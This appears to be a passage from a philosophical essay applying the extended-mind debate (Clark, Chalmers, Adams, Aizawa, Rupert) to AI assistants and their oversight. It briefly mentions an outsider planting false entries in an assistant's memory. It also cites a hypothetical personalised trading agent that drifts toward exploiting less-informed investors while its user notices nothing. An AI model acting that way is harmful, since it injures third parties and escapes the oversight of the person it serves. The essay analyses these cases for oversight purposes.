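The defender could instead drop the fourth condition, past endorsement, but then planted information could count as belief. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe information that someone had slipped into his notebook. If the other three conditions are enough, he would. By the same reasoning, an outsider who planted a false delivery time in the assistant's memory could change what the buyer believes before she had read it. Past endorsement is the only one of the four conditions that depends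 on where the content came from, so it is more useful for software that takes in emails from strangers than for a notebook.

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) responds to generative AI by proposing "midtended" cognition, a category between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into outside resources. The term suits a draft that the buyer and the assistant revise in turns, because it would be odd to call the result either wholly hers or something she had looked up. But an overseer can't tell from the term who should check the draft.

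### The cost of trust

Automatic endorsement causes a more serious difficulty, because the trust that counts towards an extension also weakens the user's checking. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are errors. The warehouse manager checks 40% of the actions, chosen at random, and spots 70% of the errors among those he checks. He therefore looks at 16 of the errors, catches about 11 and lets about 29 pass. The buyer is just as good at spotting errors but checks only 5% of the actions. She looks at 2 of the errors, catches one or two and lets about 39 pass. In general:

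errors that pass = total errors × (1 − share checked × share spotted)

The buyer is more closely coupled to the assistant than the manager is and less protected from its mistakes, but she makes 350 fewer checks. Those checks would have caught about 10 more errors, or one for every 36 checks. The manager may be wasting his time on them if a typical error is a clumsy delivery confirmation, but probably not if it commits the company to a bad contract.

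Even someone who checked all 1,000 actions and spotted 70% of the 40 errors would let 12 pass. If the assistant made only 10 errors in 1,000 actions, the buyer would let about 10 pass with hardly any checking, far fewer than the manager lets pass with the worse assistant. The buyer's trust may therefore be reasonable, but the coupling conditions measure how much she trusts the assistant, whether or not that trust is justified.

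A developer can update the buyer's assistant overnight, and she will then be trusting one system because of her experience with another. A defender could point out that Inga doesn't check her memory either, and nobody proposes to appoint an overseer for it, but nobody can rewrite her memory that quickly without brain surgery.

### How often people accept output unchecked

Good evidence shows that people approve most of what coding agents ask to do, but approving a request differs from accepting an answer without checking it. Research on unchecked acceptance indicates the general direction more than how often it happens.

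*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of this research, including a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, covering 936 real uses of generative AI. The more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they did. We would expect this given the trust problem, but it doesn't prove that workers checked too little, because people may be most confident in AI for tasks it does well, where less checking makes sense.

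The review also covers an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of those using the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. They may have accepted text without taking much of it in. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, since it is small and a published comment identifies problems with its analysis and reporting.

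People may also absorb an AI system's views without deciding to. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, cites an experiment in which interacting with a language model moved people's stated opinions towards its output, and the shift lasted after the interaction ended. Zhao acknowledges that the result might reflect anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to whatever they saw first.

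Margondai and colleagues call automatic endorsement the dominant failure of teams of humans and AI. But the largest synthesis they draw on pools experiments that mostly predate today's language models and often used simple classification systems.

Users might also become worse at spotting errors when they do check. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. If a similar decline reduced the share of errors the warehouse manager catches when he checks from 70% to 50%, he would let 32 errors pass instead of 29.

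But only 19 doctors took part in the colonoscopy study, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. By contrast, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills. Generative AI might have a different effect because it takes over composing as well as calculating. Margondai and colleagues consider this an open question, and the evidence so far supports that view.

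### Conditions that leave room for checking

Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model fails the original conditions, because people should not automatically endorse what it produces. They call such a model "consulted, not extended". Others have proposed conditions that a system could meet even if its user checks its output.

One way to measure coupling is to see what the user loses when the system is removed. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person so as to aid or improve her cognition. Under this definition, she loses at least all of that benefit when the extender is absent. She would lose more if her own abilities had declined while she used it, leaving her worse off than before she had it. The definition doesn't mention trust. An employer could test for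 the loss by taking an AI assistant away for a week.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who feeds a novel into a translation program and gets back a finished text has outsourced the job. But someone who knows a little of both languages can work through the text with the program, correcting the translation where it makes no sense, and the two together may do much better than either would alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count this as extension, and here the checking is part of what couples the person to the program.

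The removal test is weak by itself, because people also do worse without electricity or a good colleague. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore add that an extender must lack autonomy; otherwise the relationship is a collaboration. The buyer's assistant might have qualified as an extender in the first month, when it drafted replies for her to edit, but it would not have in the third, however much she had come to depend on it.

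They also see a commercial reason to blur this line. Makers of AI extenders can put responsibility on the user, as software licences usually do, so companies may be tempted to employ an "extended" human where the law forbids an autonomous system or requires a human supervisor. A vendor's claim that its product is simply part of the user therefore deserves some suspicion.

A different response is to keep trusting but choose more carefully what to trust. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources. On that view, telling people to keep AI out of their thinking is unrealistic. He recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which means critically monitoring what they let in.

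Selective checking could help a lot. Suppose the buyer still checks only 50 of the 1,000 actions but picks the riskiest, which contain half of the 40 errors. If she spots 70% of those, she catches 14 and misses 26, a better result than the manager gets from 400 random checks. But she has to know where errors are likely to be. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users expect an agent's more serious failures to be harder to notice. The assistant's stated confidence may not help her either. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models reported 80–100% confidence whether or not they were right, though newer models may do better.

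Robert Clowes, one of the makers of Digital Andy, had earlier proposed a condition he calls epistemic possession, under which a resource counts as part of someone's mind only if she can inspect, police and revise it, at least minimally. The buyer can do this with her stored notes, which she can open and correct, but not with the model that interprets them. A buyer who could open every note but never does would still meet the condition. The condition is more useful as a requirement on the product, because it is easy to verify and lets a user start checking whenever she has reason to.

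It is also possible to give up on a single verdict. Heersmink's *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2015) describes the relation between a person and an outside resource along eight dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

- information flow, or how information passes between the person and the resource
- reliability of access
- durability of the relationship
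- trust
- procedural transparency, or how little attention it takes to use the resource
- informational transparency, or how easily the person can understand what it presents
- individualisation, or how far it is tailored to her
- transformation, or how far using it has changed the way she thinks

Trust is only one of the eight dimensions, so a careful user can be closely integrated with a system and still check it. The profile can show why someone might fail to notice a problem. If the buyer scores very high on procedural transparency, for instance, she may hardly realize when she is relying on the assistant. The profile does not, however, give an overseer a yes-or-no answer.

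The most demanding proposal, Zhao's, requires a system to meet three conditions together to count as integrated with its user rather than as a tool.

*Bidirectional adaptation* means that the system learns how a particular user makes decisions, and the user changes in ways that depend on that system. If she could switch to an equivalent product without doing worse, she has not adapted in the required sense. Zhao suggests a minimum of six months. This is meant to exclude spell-checkers, which people adapt to without making them part of their thinking.

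*Functional equivalence* means that judges cannot tell the system's output from the user's, and that the system handles new situations about as consistently as she does. Its internal representations must also be structured like hers. For example, if she regards two suppliers as similar, the system should represent them as similar.

*Causal coupling* means that changing the system changes what the user goes on to think. Zhao writes this as

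P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁)

where H is the human's state, A is the AI system's state and t is the time. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the AI system's state to a′ instead of just observing it. An employer could alter what the assistant suggests on randomly chosen days and see whether the buyer's decisions differed on those days. The effect also has to be specific to her. A search engine influences everybody's searches in much the same way, so it doesn't qualify.

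An experiment of this kind improves on logs. The buyer and the assistant may agree only because both have read the same supplier's email, and a randomised change can rule this out. Zhao also suggests distinguishing integration from deskilling by testing the person both alone and with the system. In integration, the pair does at least as well as the person did alone at the start, whereas in deskilling both the pair and the person alone get worse at unfamiliar problems.

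The framework has some awkward results, however. Zhao sorts systems into five levels and puts notebooks at the bottom, as tools, so Otto's notebook would not be an extension of his mind. The line between tools and parts of the mind falls at the third level, which includes GitHub Copilot and personal AI assistants. But systems only reach functional equivalence, one of the three conditions Zhao says are necessary, at the fourth level.

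Zhao also disagrees with Hernández-Orallo and Vold about agents, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Zhao considers companies that train an agent on an employee's messages and decisions, then have it send emails and approve requests in her place. Zhao would count such an agent as part of the employee's cognitive architecture if it met the three conditions, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold would not, because it is autonomous. Zhao's conditions don't require the employee to read the agent's emails, so a company could show that an agent was fully integrated with an employee without showing that anyone was checking it.

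### Help that feels like one's own action

Closely coupled users may check less for another reason. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, proposes that when a personalised system reliably does what its user would have done, she experiences its actions as her own and so doesn't examine them as she would someone else's. The paper calls this state proxy agency. Nobody has yet shown that it happens with deployed agents.

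The paper's example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like hers, and she overrides none of them. As markets tighten, the agent starts to exploit thinly traded securities at the expense of less informed investors. She may be able to see these trades, but they look to her like her own strategy working well. Unlike a user with approval fatigue, who has stopped reading, she could read everything and still find nothing to object to, so showing her more information might not help.

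The psychological support comes from experiments on actions much simpler than an agent trading for someone over several months. Chambon and Haggard found in 2012 that people felt more in control of an action when a compatible cue had made it easier to select, even though they performed the movement equally well either way. Other research has found that automation can reduce the feeling of control, as YouTube's autoplay does. The paper's explanation is that a system's action feels like a person's own when it fits her intention and alien when it overrides it. This is plausible, but studies of automation have not yet tested it for moral judgements about what a personalised agent does.

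If the hypothesis is right, a user should be slow to override a personalised agent that drifts gradually towards harmful behaviour. An employer could test this in a simulated negotiation by making the buyer's assistant a little more aggressive towards suppliers each day and recording when she steps in. It could then compare her with users of an assistant that had learned nothing about them. If she stepped in just as quickly, that would count against the hypothesis. If she was slower, asking her to check more often might achieve little, because the aggressive emails would still seem to her like her own way of negotiating.

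## Whether close coupling makes the system part of the user

Suppose the buyer scores close to 100% on every coupling measure. She consults the assistant before each order, it always answers, she trusts what it tells her, and the answers come from notes she dictated herself. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two strong critics of the extended mind thesis, think it doesn't follow that the assistant has become part of her mind, even though that conclusion seems natural.

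### The pencil and the muscle

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) opens with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They think Clark is committed to an answer like this because he counts using pencil and paper to do sums as part of a person's cognitive processing. Putting a pencil in a mathematician's hand doesn't make the pencil do arithmetic.

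Their more serious example comes from anatomy. When the nerve cells leading into a muscle release their chemical signal, the muscle contracts. The two are very closely coupled, but the nerve cells are not part of the muscle, and releasing the signal is not part of contracting. Adams and Aizawa call inferring "part of" from "coupled to" the coupling-constitution fallacy. *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2015) explains that the objection applies even if two things are always coupled.

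The inference is easier to examine in symbols. Let C(x, y) mean that x is coupled to y, and P(x, y) that x is part of y's cognitive system. Let a be the assistant and b the buyer. The argument is then:

1. C(a, b)
2. Therefore, P(a, b)

This is invalid as it stands. It needs a further premise about every thing x and every thinker y:

∀x ∀y (C(x, y) → P(x, y))

If "coupled" just means causally connected, this premise is false, since the buyer is causally connected to her kettle. But defenders of the thesis don't need anything so broad. Let K(x, y) stand for coupling that meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions. They need only:

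∀x ∀y (K(x, y) → P(x, y))

The example of the nerve and the muscle doesn't refute this narrower premise, because a muscle doesn't consult a nerve or trust what it finds there. Adams and Aizawa do offer an example against it, a rock that someone always has to hand, uses often and trusts implicitly. But it is hard to see what trusting a rock would mean unless the rock carried information, and a rock with addresses scratched on it would do the same job as Otto's notebook. The examples therefore don't refute the narrower premise, but its only support is the parity principle and a judgment about Otto that the critics don't share.

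Kagan and Lassiter made a related point in 2013, in a passage that *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* quotes. Two properties can be distinct even if having one guarantees having the other. Having kidneys is a different property from being a chordate (the group of animals that includes the vertebrates), but a law of nature could still ensure that everything with kidneys is a chordate. Likewise, coupling and parthood may be different relations even if the right kind of coupling always guarantees parthood. The difference between the relations is therefore not enough to refute the thesis. But this point gives no reason to think that coupling does guarantee parthood, so the charge of fallacy amounts to a demand for an argument that it does.

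*The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* also has a reply to the anatomical example. Nerves are not part of muscles, but both are part of a neuromuscular system. A defender could likewise say that the assistant and the buyer's brain are both part of a larger system. That seems right, but the defender would still have to show that this larger system is her mind. The buyer and her suppliers are also parts of a larger system, a supply chain, but that does not make the suppliers part of her.

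### What Clark thinks coupling does

Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* (2010), offers a matching joke. Why did the V4 neuron think there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. A single neuron in V4, a brain region involved in vision, doesn't think, however well connected it is, but it is still part of the monkey's visual system. So a pencil's inability to think doesn't show that it can't be part of something that thinks. Wholes often have properties that their parts lack. A moral agent may have to be able to reason about the good of others, but nobody expects each part of her brain to do so.

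On this account, coupling determines which cognitive system, if any, an object belongs to, but doesn't by itself make the object cognitive. Clark suspects that his critics need coupling for the same purpose. Even if they are right that only things of a certain nature can be parts of a mind, brain cells in two different people have the same nature. Something else must make each cell part of one person's mind rather than the other's, and the obvious candidate is how the cell is connected to the rest of the brain.

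Clark also has to say why some couplings count and others don't. His *Curing Cognitive Hiccups* (2007) gives the example of raindrops on a window, which might prompt someone to think about poetry without being part of her thinking. Nothing selected or maintained the rain to help her think. He contrasts this with a turbocharged engine, whose exhaust drives a device that forces more air into the engine, increasing its power. Gestures may work like this, since people produce them while thinking and the gestures then help them think. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* generalises this into the condition that a person's output must return to her as input and improve the process.

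This condition separates the buyer's jobs fairly well. When she writes a rough reply, reads the assistant's revision and rewrites it, her output keeps coming back to her. Her dictated notes also come back, though perhaps months later. In the third month's negotiation, most of the loop is between the assistant and the suppliers, and she sees only the final deal. So even on Clark's view, there is less reason to count the negotiating as her thinking than to count the drafting.

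The two sides are also partly arguing about different claims. Clark says that he and Chalmers argued only that minds would extend in some fairly easily imaginable circumstances, and that they left open whether any actual minds do. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* replies that hardly anyone disputes that possibility, and that the radical claim is that minds extend into tools in many everyday cases. An overseer needs to know about an actual assistant, so even if Clark is right, someone would still have to show that this particular buyer and assistant meet his conditions.

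### Whether there is a boundary to find

The philosophers of science Don Ross and James Ladyman think both sides have misunderstood the question. They argue that the distinction between causing something and constituting it relies on picturing the world as a container of little things that bump into each other, and that physicists gave up this picture long ago. *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* describes their example of water, which philosophers often use as a clear case of one thing being made of another. Ross and Ladyman say that water's wetness and conductivity emerge from processes that take a short but real amount of time, and that physicists have no use for asking whether those processes constitute water or cause it.

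Ross and Ladyman use economics, which they consider a mature science, to answer the objection that psychology, unlike physics, might still need the distinction. An economist who models an insurance market treats some variables as internal to the model and others as external. A colleague with a different question may divide them differently, and neither is wrong about where the market really ends. A mature science of the mind might likewise draw the boundary at the skull for some questions and elsewhere for others.

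Kersten (2016), in a commentary on Ross and Ladyman's chapter *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences* (2010), quotes them as denying that there is any general fact about what is and isn't a cognitive system. They think modellers should draw boundaries wherever doing so captures the phenomena most efficiently. If they are right, Adams and Aizawa lose their objection, but this also weakens Clark's position, because it would be no truer that the buyer's mind includes her assistant than that it doesn't.

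Kersten thinks there is, at least sometimes, a fact about whether something outside the brain is part of the system that thinks. His example is Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players move toy vehicles around a board. A player could picture the board and solve the puzzle in her head, but research suggests that people often look, think, move a car and look again. Kersten says that he specified the task before asking what carried it out, so the answer could have been "only the brain", but in this case it includes the board. The evidence shows that people use the board, but Adams and Aizawa dispute that repeated use makes it part of the system that thinks, so the example won't persuade them.

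Ross and Ladyman's position is convenient for an overseer, who usually has a definite purpose. An employer who wants to predict how many bad orders will go out should study the buyer and the assistant together, because the number depends on both the assistant's errors and the buyer's checking. The employer has to look at them separately to decide whose settings to change. But anyone can choose a purpose that suits them. A vendor that wants to avoid liability has a reason to draw one boundary around the product and its user, and Ross and Ladyman's standard of efficient modelling wouldn't settle whether a court should accept it.

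### Content that nobody assigned

Adams and Aizawa also offer an alternative to coupling. They write that what makes X part of a mind is "the nature of X, of course". They propose two requirements for a cognitive process but admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

The first requirement is *non-derived content*, which is content that doesn't depend on convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, whereas a thought about a tree doesn't get its content from any agreement. Philosophers disagree about what gives thoughts their content, but many look for a natural relation, such as a causal one, between brain states and things in the world. Adams and Aizawa add that people couldn't settle the content of brain states by convention if they tried. To agree that a yellow flag means surrender, a community must be able to identify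 yellow flags, and nobody can identify the particular brain state that carries someone's wish to visit a restaurant. On their view, a process that involves no non-derived content is not cognitive. Otto's notebook fails this requirement because its words get their meaning from convention.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replies with the example of someone who solves a problem by imagining two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for the things that belong to both sets. The overlap's meaning is conventional, but the imagining is clearly part of her thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that Clark has confused the history of a mental image with what gives it content. Nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but it doesn't follow that a convention gives those images their content.

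Clark's other example seems stronger to me than the diagram would suggest, though it is science fiction.

If Martians' brains stored pictures of printed pages that they could later recall and read, few people would deny that the pictures were part of their memory, even though the words in them mean what they do by convention. It is unclear why conventional content should disqualify Otto's notebook if it doesn't disqualify a store inside the head. Clark accepts that a mind may need some non-derived content. But Otto's brain has plenty of it when he reads his notebook, and Clark sees no reason why every part of the process must contain it.

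The second requirement concerns causal processes. Adams and Aizawa argue that brains process information in distinctive ways, while tools work in any number of ways. A digital camera, a radio and a piece of string have so little in common that no science could cover people together with all their tools. Clark replies that the brain's own processes may also be varied. Conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide a hand may work quite differently, but both belong to the study of the mind. Adams and Aizawa respond that a brain contains a limited number of mechanisms, whereas people can build tools on any principle they like. This difference is real, but it is a stronger objection to a general science of people and tools than to any particular extension, because a single closely coupled assistant doesn't have that open-ended variety.

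### Relying on a thing without including it

*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) defends a more modest view, embedded cognition, on which thinking depends heavily on outside resources that are not part of it. Rupert describes a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could find his friend by comparing everything he sees with a detailed memory of his friend's face, but it is much easier to look for the only thing that moves. The contents of the room save him a lot of mental work, but that is no reason to count them as part of his mind.

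Some writers argue that because nobody can fully understand human thinking without studying its surroundings, the surroundings must be part of it. Rupert finds that this argument is also missing a premise. By the same reasoning, Germany's economy in the 1920s would be part of its invasion of Poland, since historians need to know about the economy to understand the invasion. A defender could add the premise that researchers should treat A and B as a single system whenever A's relation to B matters enough for understanding A. But almost everything is related to everything else, so a loose version of this premise produces either a huge number of short-lived systems or a single enormous one.

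Rupert's case for preferring the embedded view rests on conservatism. If both views explain the same behaviour equally well, researchers should choose the one that disturbs less of what they already believe. (He also argues from research on memory that the extended view explains less, which bears more on parity.)

Clark denies that the two views are equal. *Curing Cognitive Hiccups* discusses an experiment in which people programmed a video recorder, sometimes with the screen in view and sometimes relying on memory or having to remove a barrier to look. They used whichever source was quickest, without favouring what was in their heads. Clark concludes that problem-solving is impartial between inner and outer resources, so a theory that puts a boundary at the skull will miss how people solve problems. But a defender of the embedded view can accept that people are impartial about which resources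 they use and reply that this doesn't show that those resources are part of them.

Vold and Schlimm (2019), in *Extended mathematical cognition*, say the likely result is a stalemate. Critics of the embedded view call it trivial, because everyone agrees that minds rely on their surroundings. Its defenders see no reason to claim anything stronger. Each side thinks the other has the burden of proof, and the available experiments don't seem to favour either.

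### How much of the internet gets in

Rupert also argues that Clark and Chalmers's conditions are too broad. In his example, Otto can always call directory assistance for someone's phone number, gets an answer easily and believes what he hears. He therefore meets the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement, so by this standard he would already know the number of every listed stranger, which Rupert considers absurd.

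An AI assistant with web search makes the problem worse. If constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough for information to count as a user's belief, and the buyer accepts the assistant's answers automatically, then she already has beliefs about the population of every town in Portugal, even though she has never thought about most of these towns.

Requiring past endorsement would exclude the strangers' numbers from Otto's mind, since he has never considered them. But Rupert thinks this solution seriously weakens Clark and Chalmers's position. Conscious endorsement presumably happens inside the head. If something outside can become part of the mind only after something inside has approved it, then the skull is an important boundary after all, and it is more natural to say that Otto uses his notebook than that it is part of his mind. A defender can accept that what is inside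 the head has some special status, because the thesis requires only that some parts of the mind lie outside. Rupert grants that this is consistent, but it makes the extended view less different from his own.

Weaker substitutes don't work as well. One requires the person to have caused the outside record to exist. Rupert replies that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke and have no idea what is in it. Similarly, a buyer can tell her assistant to download ten years of suppliers' catalogues without knowing what they contain.

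Clark gives a different answer in *Memento's Revenge*. Mobile access to Google doesn't count as part of someone's mind, he says, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there. A book in a home library doesn't count either. This works as long as people are sceptical of what they read online, but it makes the size of a person's mind depend on how credulous she is. If she stops checking her assistant's answers, more of the internet becomes part of her mind, although she has learned nothing. The condition about returning output handles this better. A defender could count the buyer's notes as part of her mind because they began as her own output, and exclude the population of a Portuguese town because it did not.

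### Applying the positions to a language model

The buyer's assistant includes a store of notes in English and a language model that reads them and writes replies. The positions differ on whether these components are part of the user.

| Position | Her stored notes | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| The right coupling is enough | Part of her mind, if the coupling is close | Part of her mind only for jobs where the coupling is close, which is doubtful when it writes something new |
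| Cognition needs non-derived content and certain causal processes | Not part of her mind, because the words have conventional meanings | Not part of her mind if its content is derived; otherwise undecided |
| Embedded cognition | A resource she relies on | A resource she relies on |
| Boundaries depend on the modeller's purpose | Inside or outside, depending on the question | Inside or outside, depending on the question |

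It is hard to say whether a language model's content is derived. The text it produces has conventional meanings, like any other English text. Its internal states are long lists of numbers, and nobody decided what those numbers would mean. Training adjusted them automatically until the model predicted text well. Unlike brain states, they are easy for engineers to pick out, so people could in principle agree on meanings for some of them, although the states got their functions from training and not from any such agreement.

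One could argue that the content is still derived, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Vold and Schlimm separate two senses of "derived". Content may come from the thoughts of someone who already understands it or from convention. They also distinguish giving a symbol a meaning that people already have in mind from letting a meaning emerge as people use the symbol. Sixteenth-century algebraists, for example, wrote √−1 as a solution to equations and calculated with it before anyone properly understood what it stood for. Vold and Schlimm conclude that some symbols on paper have non-derived content.

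The comparison between √−1 and a language model shows that having a social history doesn't settle whether content is derived. It is imperfect, since a community of mathematicians was working with √−1 and came to understand it. Adams and Aizawa's car example supports the same conclusion. If the invention of cars is only part of the history of people's mental images of cars, then human text might be only part of the history of a model's internal states. Adams and Aizawa would need some further reason to call the content of those states derived.

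Adams and Aizawa's second requirement has also become harder to apply. In 2010 they cited language as something brains could process and consumer electronics, including personal computers, could not. Computers now process language very well. Adams and Aizawa could answer that language models do it by a different mechanism, and that mechanisms are what matter. They have always presented their view as a claim about what the evidence supports, so new evidence about these mechanisms could change it.

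If the model's content is derived, then on Adams and Aizawa's view the model is no more part of the buyer's mind than her calculator is, whatever her coupling scores. Clark would disagree, since he thinks a part with only derived content can belong to a mind that has non-derived content elsewhere.

If instead the content is non-derived and the processes are of the right kind, the model may itself be a cognitive system, but that doesn't make it part of her. A colleague's thoughts have non-derived content too, and asking him a question doesn't make his brain part of hers. Vold and Schlimm allow that one person's memory could extend into another's head, but only if the second person played a big part in the first's daily life. Making the model part of her would still require close coupling, as Clark says.

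Rupert confines his discussion to subjects with no more than one mind. He sets aside teams, such as the crew navigating a large ship that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied, because when it comes to the mental states of groups "many of us, quite rightly, lose our bearings". If a buyer's assistant had a mind of its own, the two of them would be closer to a small crew than to Otto. Crews may think together in some sense, but people still supervise their members individually. So the more a language model resembles a mind, the less its closeness to the user supports leaving oversight to her.

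*The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that a robot's internal states might have a meaning "unknown to us and not in our service". Such non-derived content doesn't give a system goals, so it isn't yet evidence of agency. But it would be a reason to examine the model directly instead of assuming that it represents a negotiation as the buyer does.

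### Whether oversight needs the answer

For most safety duties, an overseer doesn't need to know whether the system is part of the user. Suppose an overnight update makes a buyer's AI assistant misread a supplier's terms and report a delivery time of four weeks instead of six. The buyer trusts it and orders too late. The order is late for the same reason whether the assistant is part of her mind or only something she relies on, and the same measures would have helped: testing the update first, comparing the answers with the supplier's documents, and making it easy to go back to the old version.

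Causal dependence also explains much of the harm of taking a system away. Rupert discusses Dennett's example of elderly people who can look after themselves at home, where they are surrounded by familiar landmarks and reminders, but not in an institution. Dennett says that moving them separates them from large parts of their minds, while on the embedded view it separates them from things their minds depend on. Either way, they can no longer look after themselves, and whoever plans the move should take that into account. Before wiping the buyer's notes, an IT department could use the removal test to find out how much she depends on them.

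So the metaphysics matters less than one might expect, but it could affect some duties, including the duty to respect privacy. If the notes are part of the buyer's memory, an employer who reads them comes closer to reading her mind than to inspecting company property, and owning the software may not be a good enough reason to do so. She has a claim to privacy even on the embedded view, since people have good reasons to keep diaries and medical records private without counting them as parts of anyone's mind. Counting the notes as part of her mind would strengthen that claim. It could also strengthen her claim against interference, if altering the notes meant altering her beliefs.

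The employer can act without settling the dispute. Logging the emails that the assistant sends to suppliers, while restricting access to the buyer's private notes, would protect the company on any of these views and avoid most of the damage if Clark is right. The decision is harder if the assistant's notes and outgoing messages are so mixed together that nobody can log one without the other. The company would then have to decide how much weight to give a claim that philosophers have argued about since 1998.

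Treating the assistant as part of the buyer might also affect her responsibility. If the four-week figure in the assistant counts as her own belief, her late order looks like a lapse of memory; otherwise, it looks more like the result of relying on a faulty reference book. Either way, her manager would probably ask whether she should have checked the figure. Rupert notes that Clark himself sometimes resists extending the self, partly because of concerns about agency and moral responsibility.

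Counting the product as part of the user might also give the developer more responsibility, which vendors wouldn't like. If the product really is part of her mind, then the developer whose update changed the delivery time has changed what she believes without asking her, which is more serious than selling her a faulty tool.

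## Applying the parity principle to an AI system

Critics object that close coupling doesn't show that something is part of the mind without a further argument. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that his and Clark's case always rested on such an argument, the parity principle, and never on coupling alone. So an overseer who has measured how closely the buyer and her assistant are coupled still has to apply the parity principle before calling the assistant part of her mind.

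### Thinking with a button

Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if we "would have no hesitation in recognizing" it as cognitive were it inside the head.

"The Extended Mind" introduces the principle with three people looking at shapes on a screen and judging whether each would fit into a socket. The first has to rotate the shape in her mind. The second can do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the second person's computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as thinking. But the computer and the implant perform the same computation, so anyone who counts only the implant's work needs a better reason than that the implant is inside the skull.

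The second person is an ordinary player of the computer game Tetris. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that using a button to turn a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, about 200 to select the button and 100 for the shape to turn. Turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, as well as to get it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call turning a shape to check its fit an *epistemic* action, one that changes the world to help someone think. A *pragmatic* action, such as putting cement into a hole in a dam, changes the world because someone wants the change itself. The 700 milliseconds saved explain why a player would use the button to think, but they don't make it part of the player's mind.

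This distinction limits what parity can show about an AI assistant. Searching the buyer's files is much like turning a shape to see whether it fits. But when the assistant emails a supplier to accept a price, it changes the company's obligations, which no process in a head could do. Under parity, the assistant's decision to accept the price might count as part of the buyer's thinking, but the email to the supplier would still be an act in the world.

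The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks critics have almost certainly misread the parity principle as a test of similarity, under which an outside process counts if it is enough like an inner one. The principle is closer to the screen that some orchestras use at auditions, which stops the panel from judging violinists by something irrelevant without requiring them all to play alike.

The parity principle doesn't supply a test for whether a process is cognitive. Walter (2010) argues in *Cognitive extension* that the principle therefore either can't support the claim that cognition extends beyond the head or isn't needed. Without an independent account of what makes a process cognitive, nobody can say whether the process would qualify if it happened in the head. Anyone who had such an account could apply it directly to the notebook or the assistant. Psychology has no agreed account, so an overseer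 has to rely on clear cases, such as remembering and deciding, which are enough for many office tasks.

### The test in four steps

Turned into a procedure, the principle looks like this:

1. Isolate one process. "Dealing with suppliers" is too broad, but "finding last year's price" will do.
2. Imagine the same process going on in a head, with the same inputs and results.
3. Ask whether it would count as cognitive there.
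4. Ask separately whose thinking it would be.

Clark and Chalmers don't need the fourth step for their own examples, because only the Tetris player could own the rotation. The step matters a lot with AI. When we imagine a process inside the buyer's head, we can easily assume it belongs to her just because we chose her head.

### Finding notes and drafting replies

Suppose the buyer asks what a sawmill charged for oak last spring, and the assistant finds the figure in a note she dictated. If this happened in her head, it would be remembering, so it easily passes the third step. She can't observe the search, but people can't observe how they retrieve their memories either, and Clark and Chalmers point out that retrieval still counts as cognitive. The remembering would also be hers, because she supplied the note, asked the question and will use the answer. If the assistant had found the price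 in a colleague's file, the search would still pass the third step but fail the fourth, because she would be "remembering" something she never knew.

Drafting a reply also passes the third step, because finding words for a thought is cognitive when someone does it in her head. Whose thinking it is depends on how the person and the assistant divide the writing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give the example of someone at a conference who says the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is "too...", and can't find the next word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker, who already held the opinion, adopts the word as their own.

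Generative AI can do what the colleague did repeatedly as a person writes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the result *midtended* cognition. On their definition, a system's contributions become part of a person's intentional process of making something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it.

"Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence" sorts cases by depth and width. Depth is the size of the pieces that the person and the system exchange, from finished texts down to sentences, words, single letters and eventually signals in the body and brain. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. Midtended cognition involves pieces smaller than a complete work, so a program that suggests the next few words as the user types is a good candidate. If she types "tell him no, politely" and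 gets back a whole email, the exchange is a conversation instead, even if the assistant has read all her old emails and imitates her perfectly.

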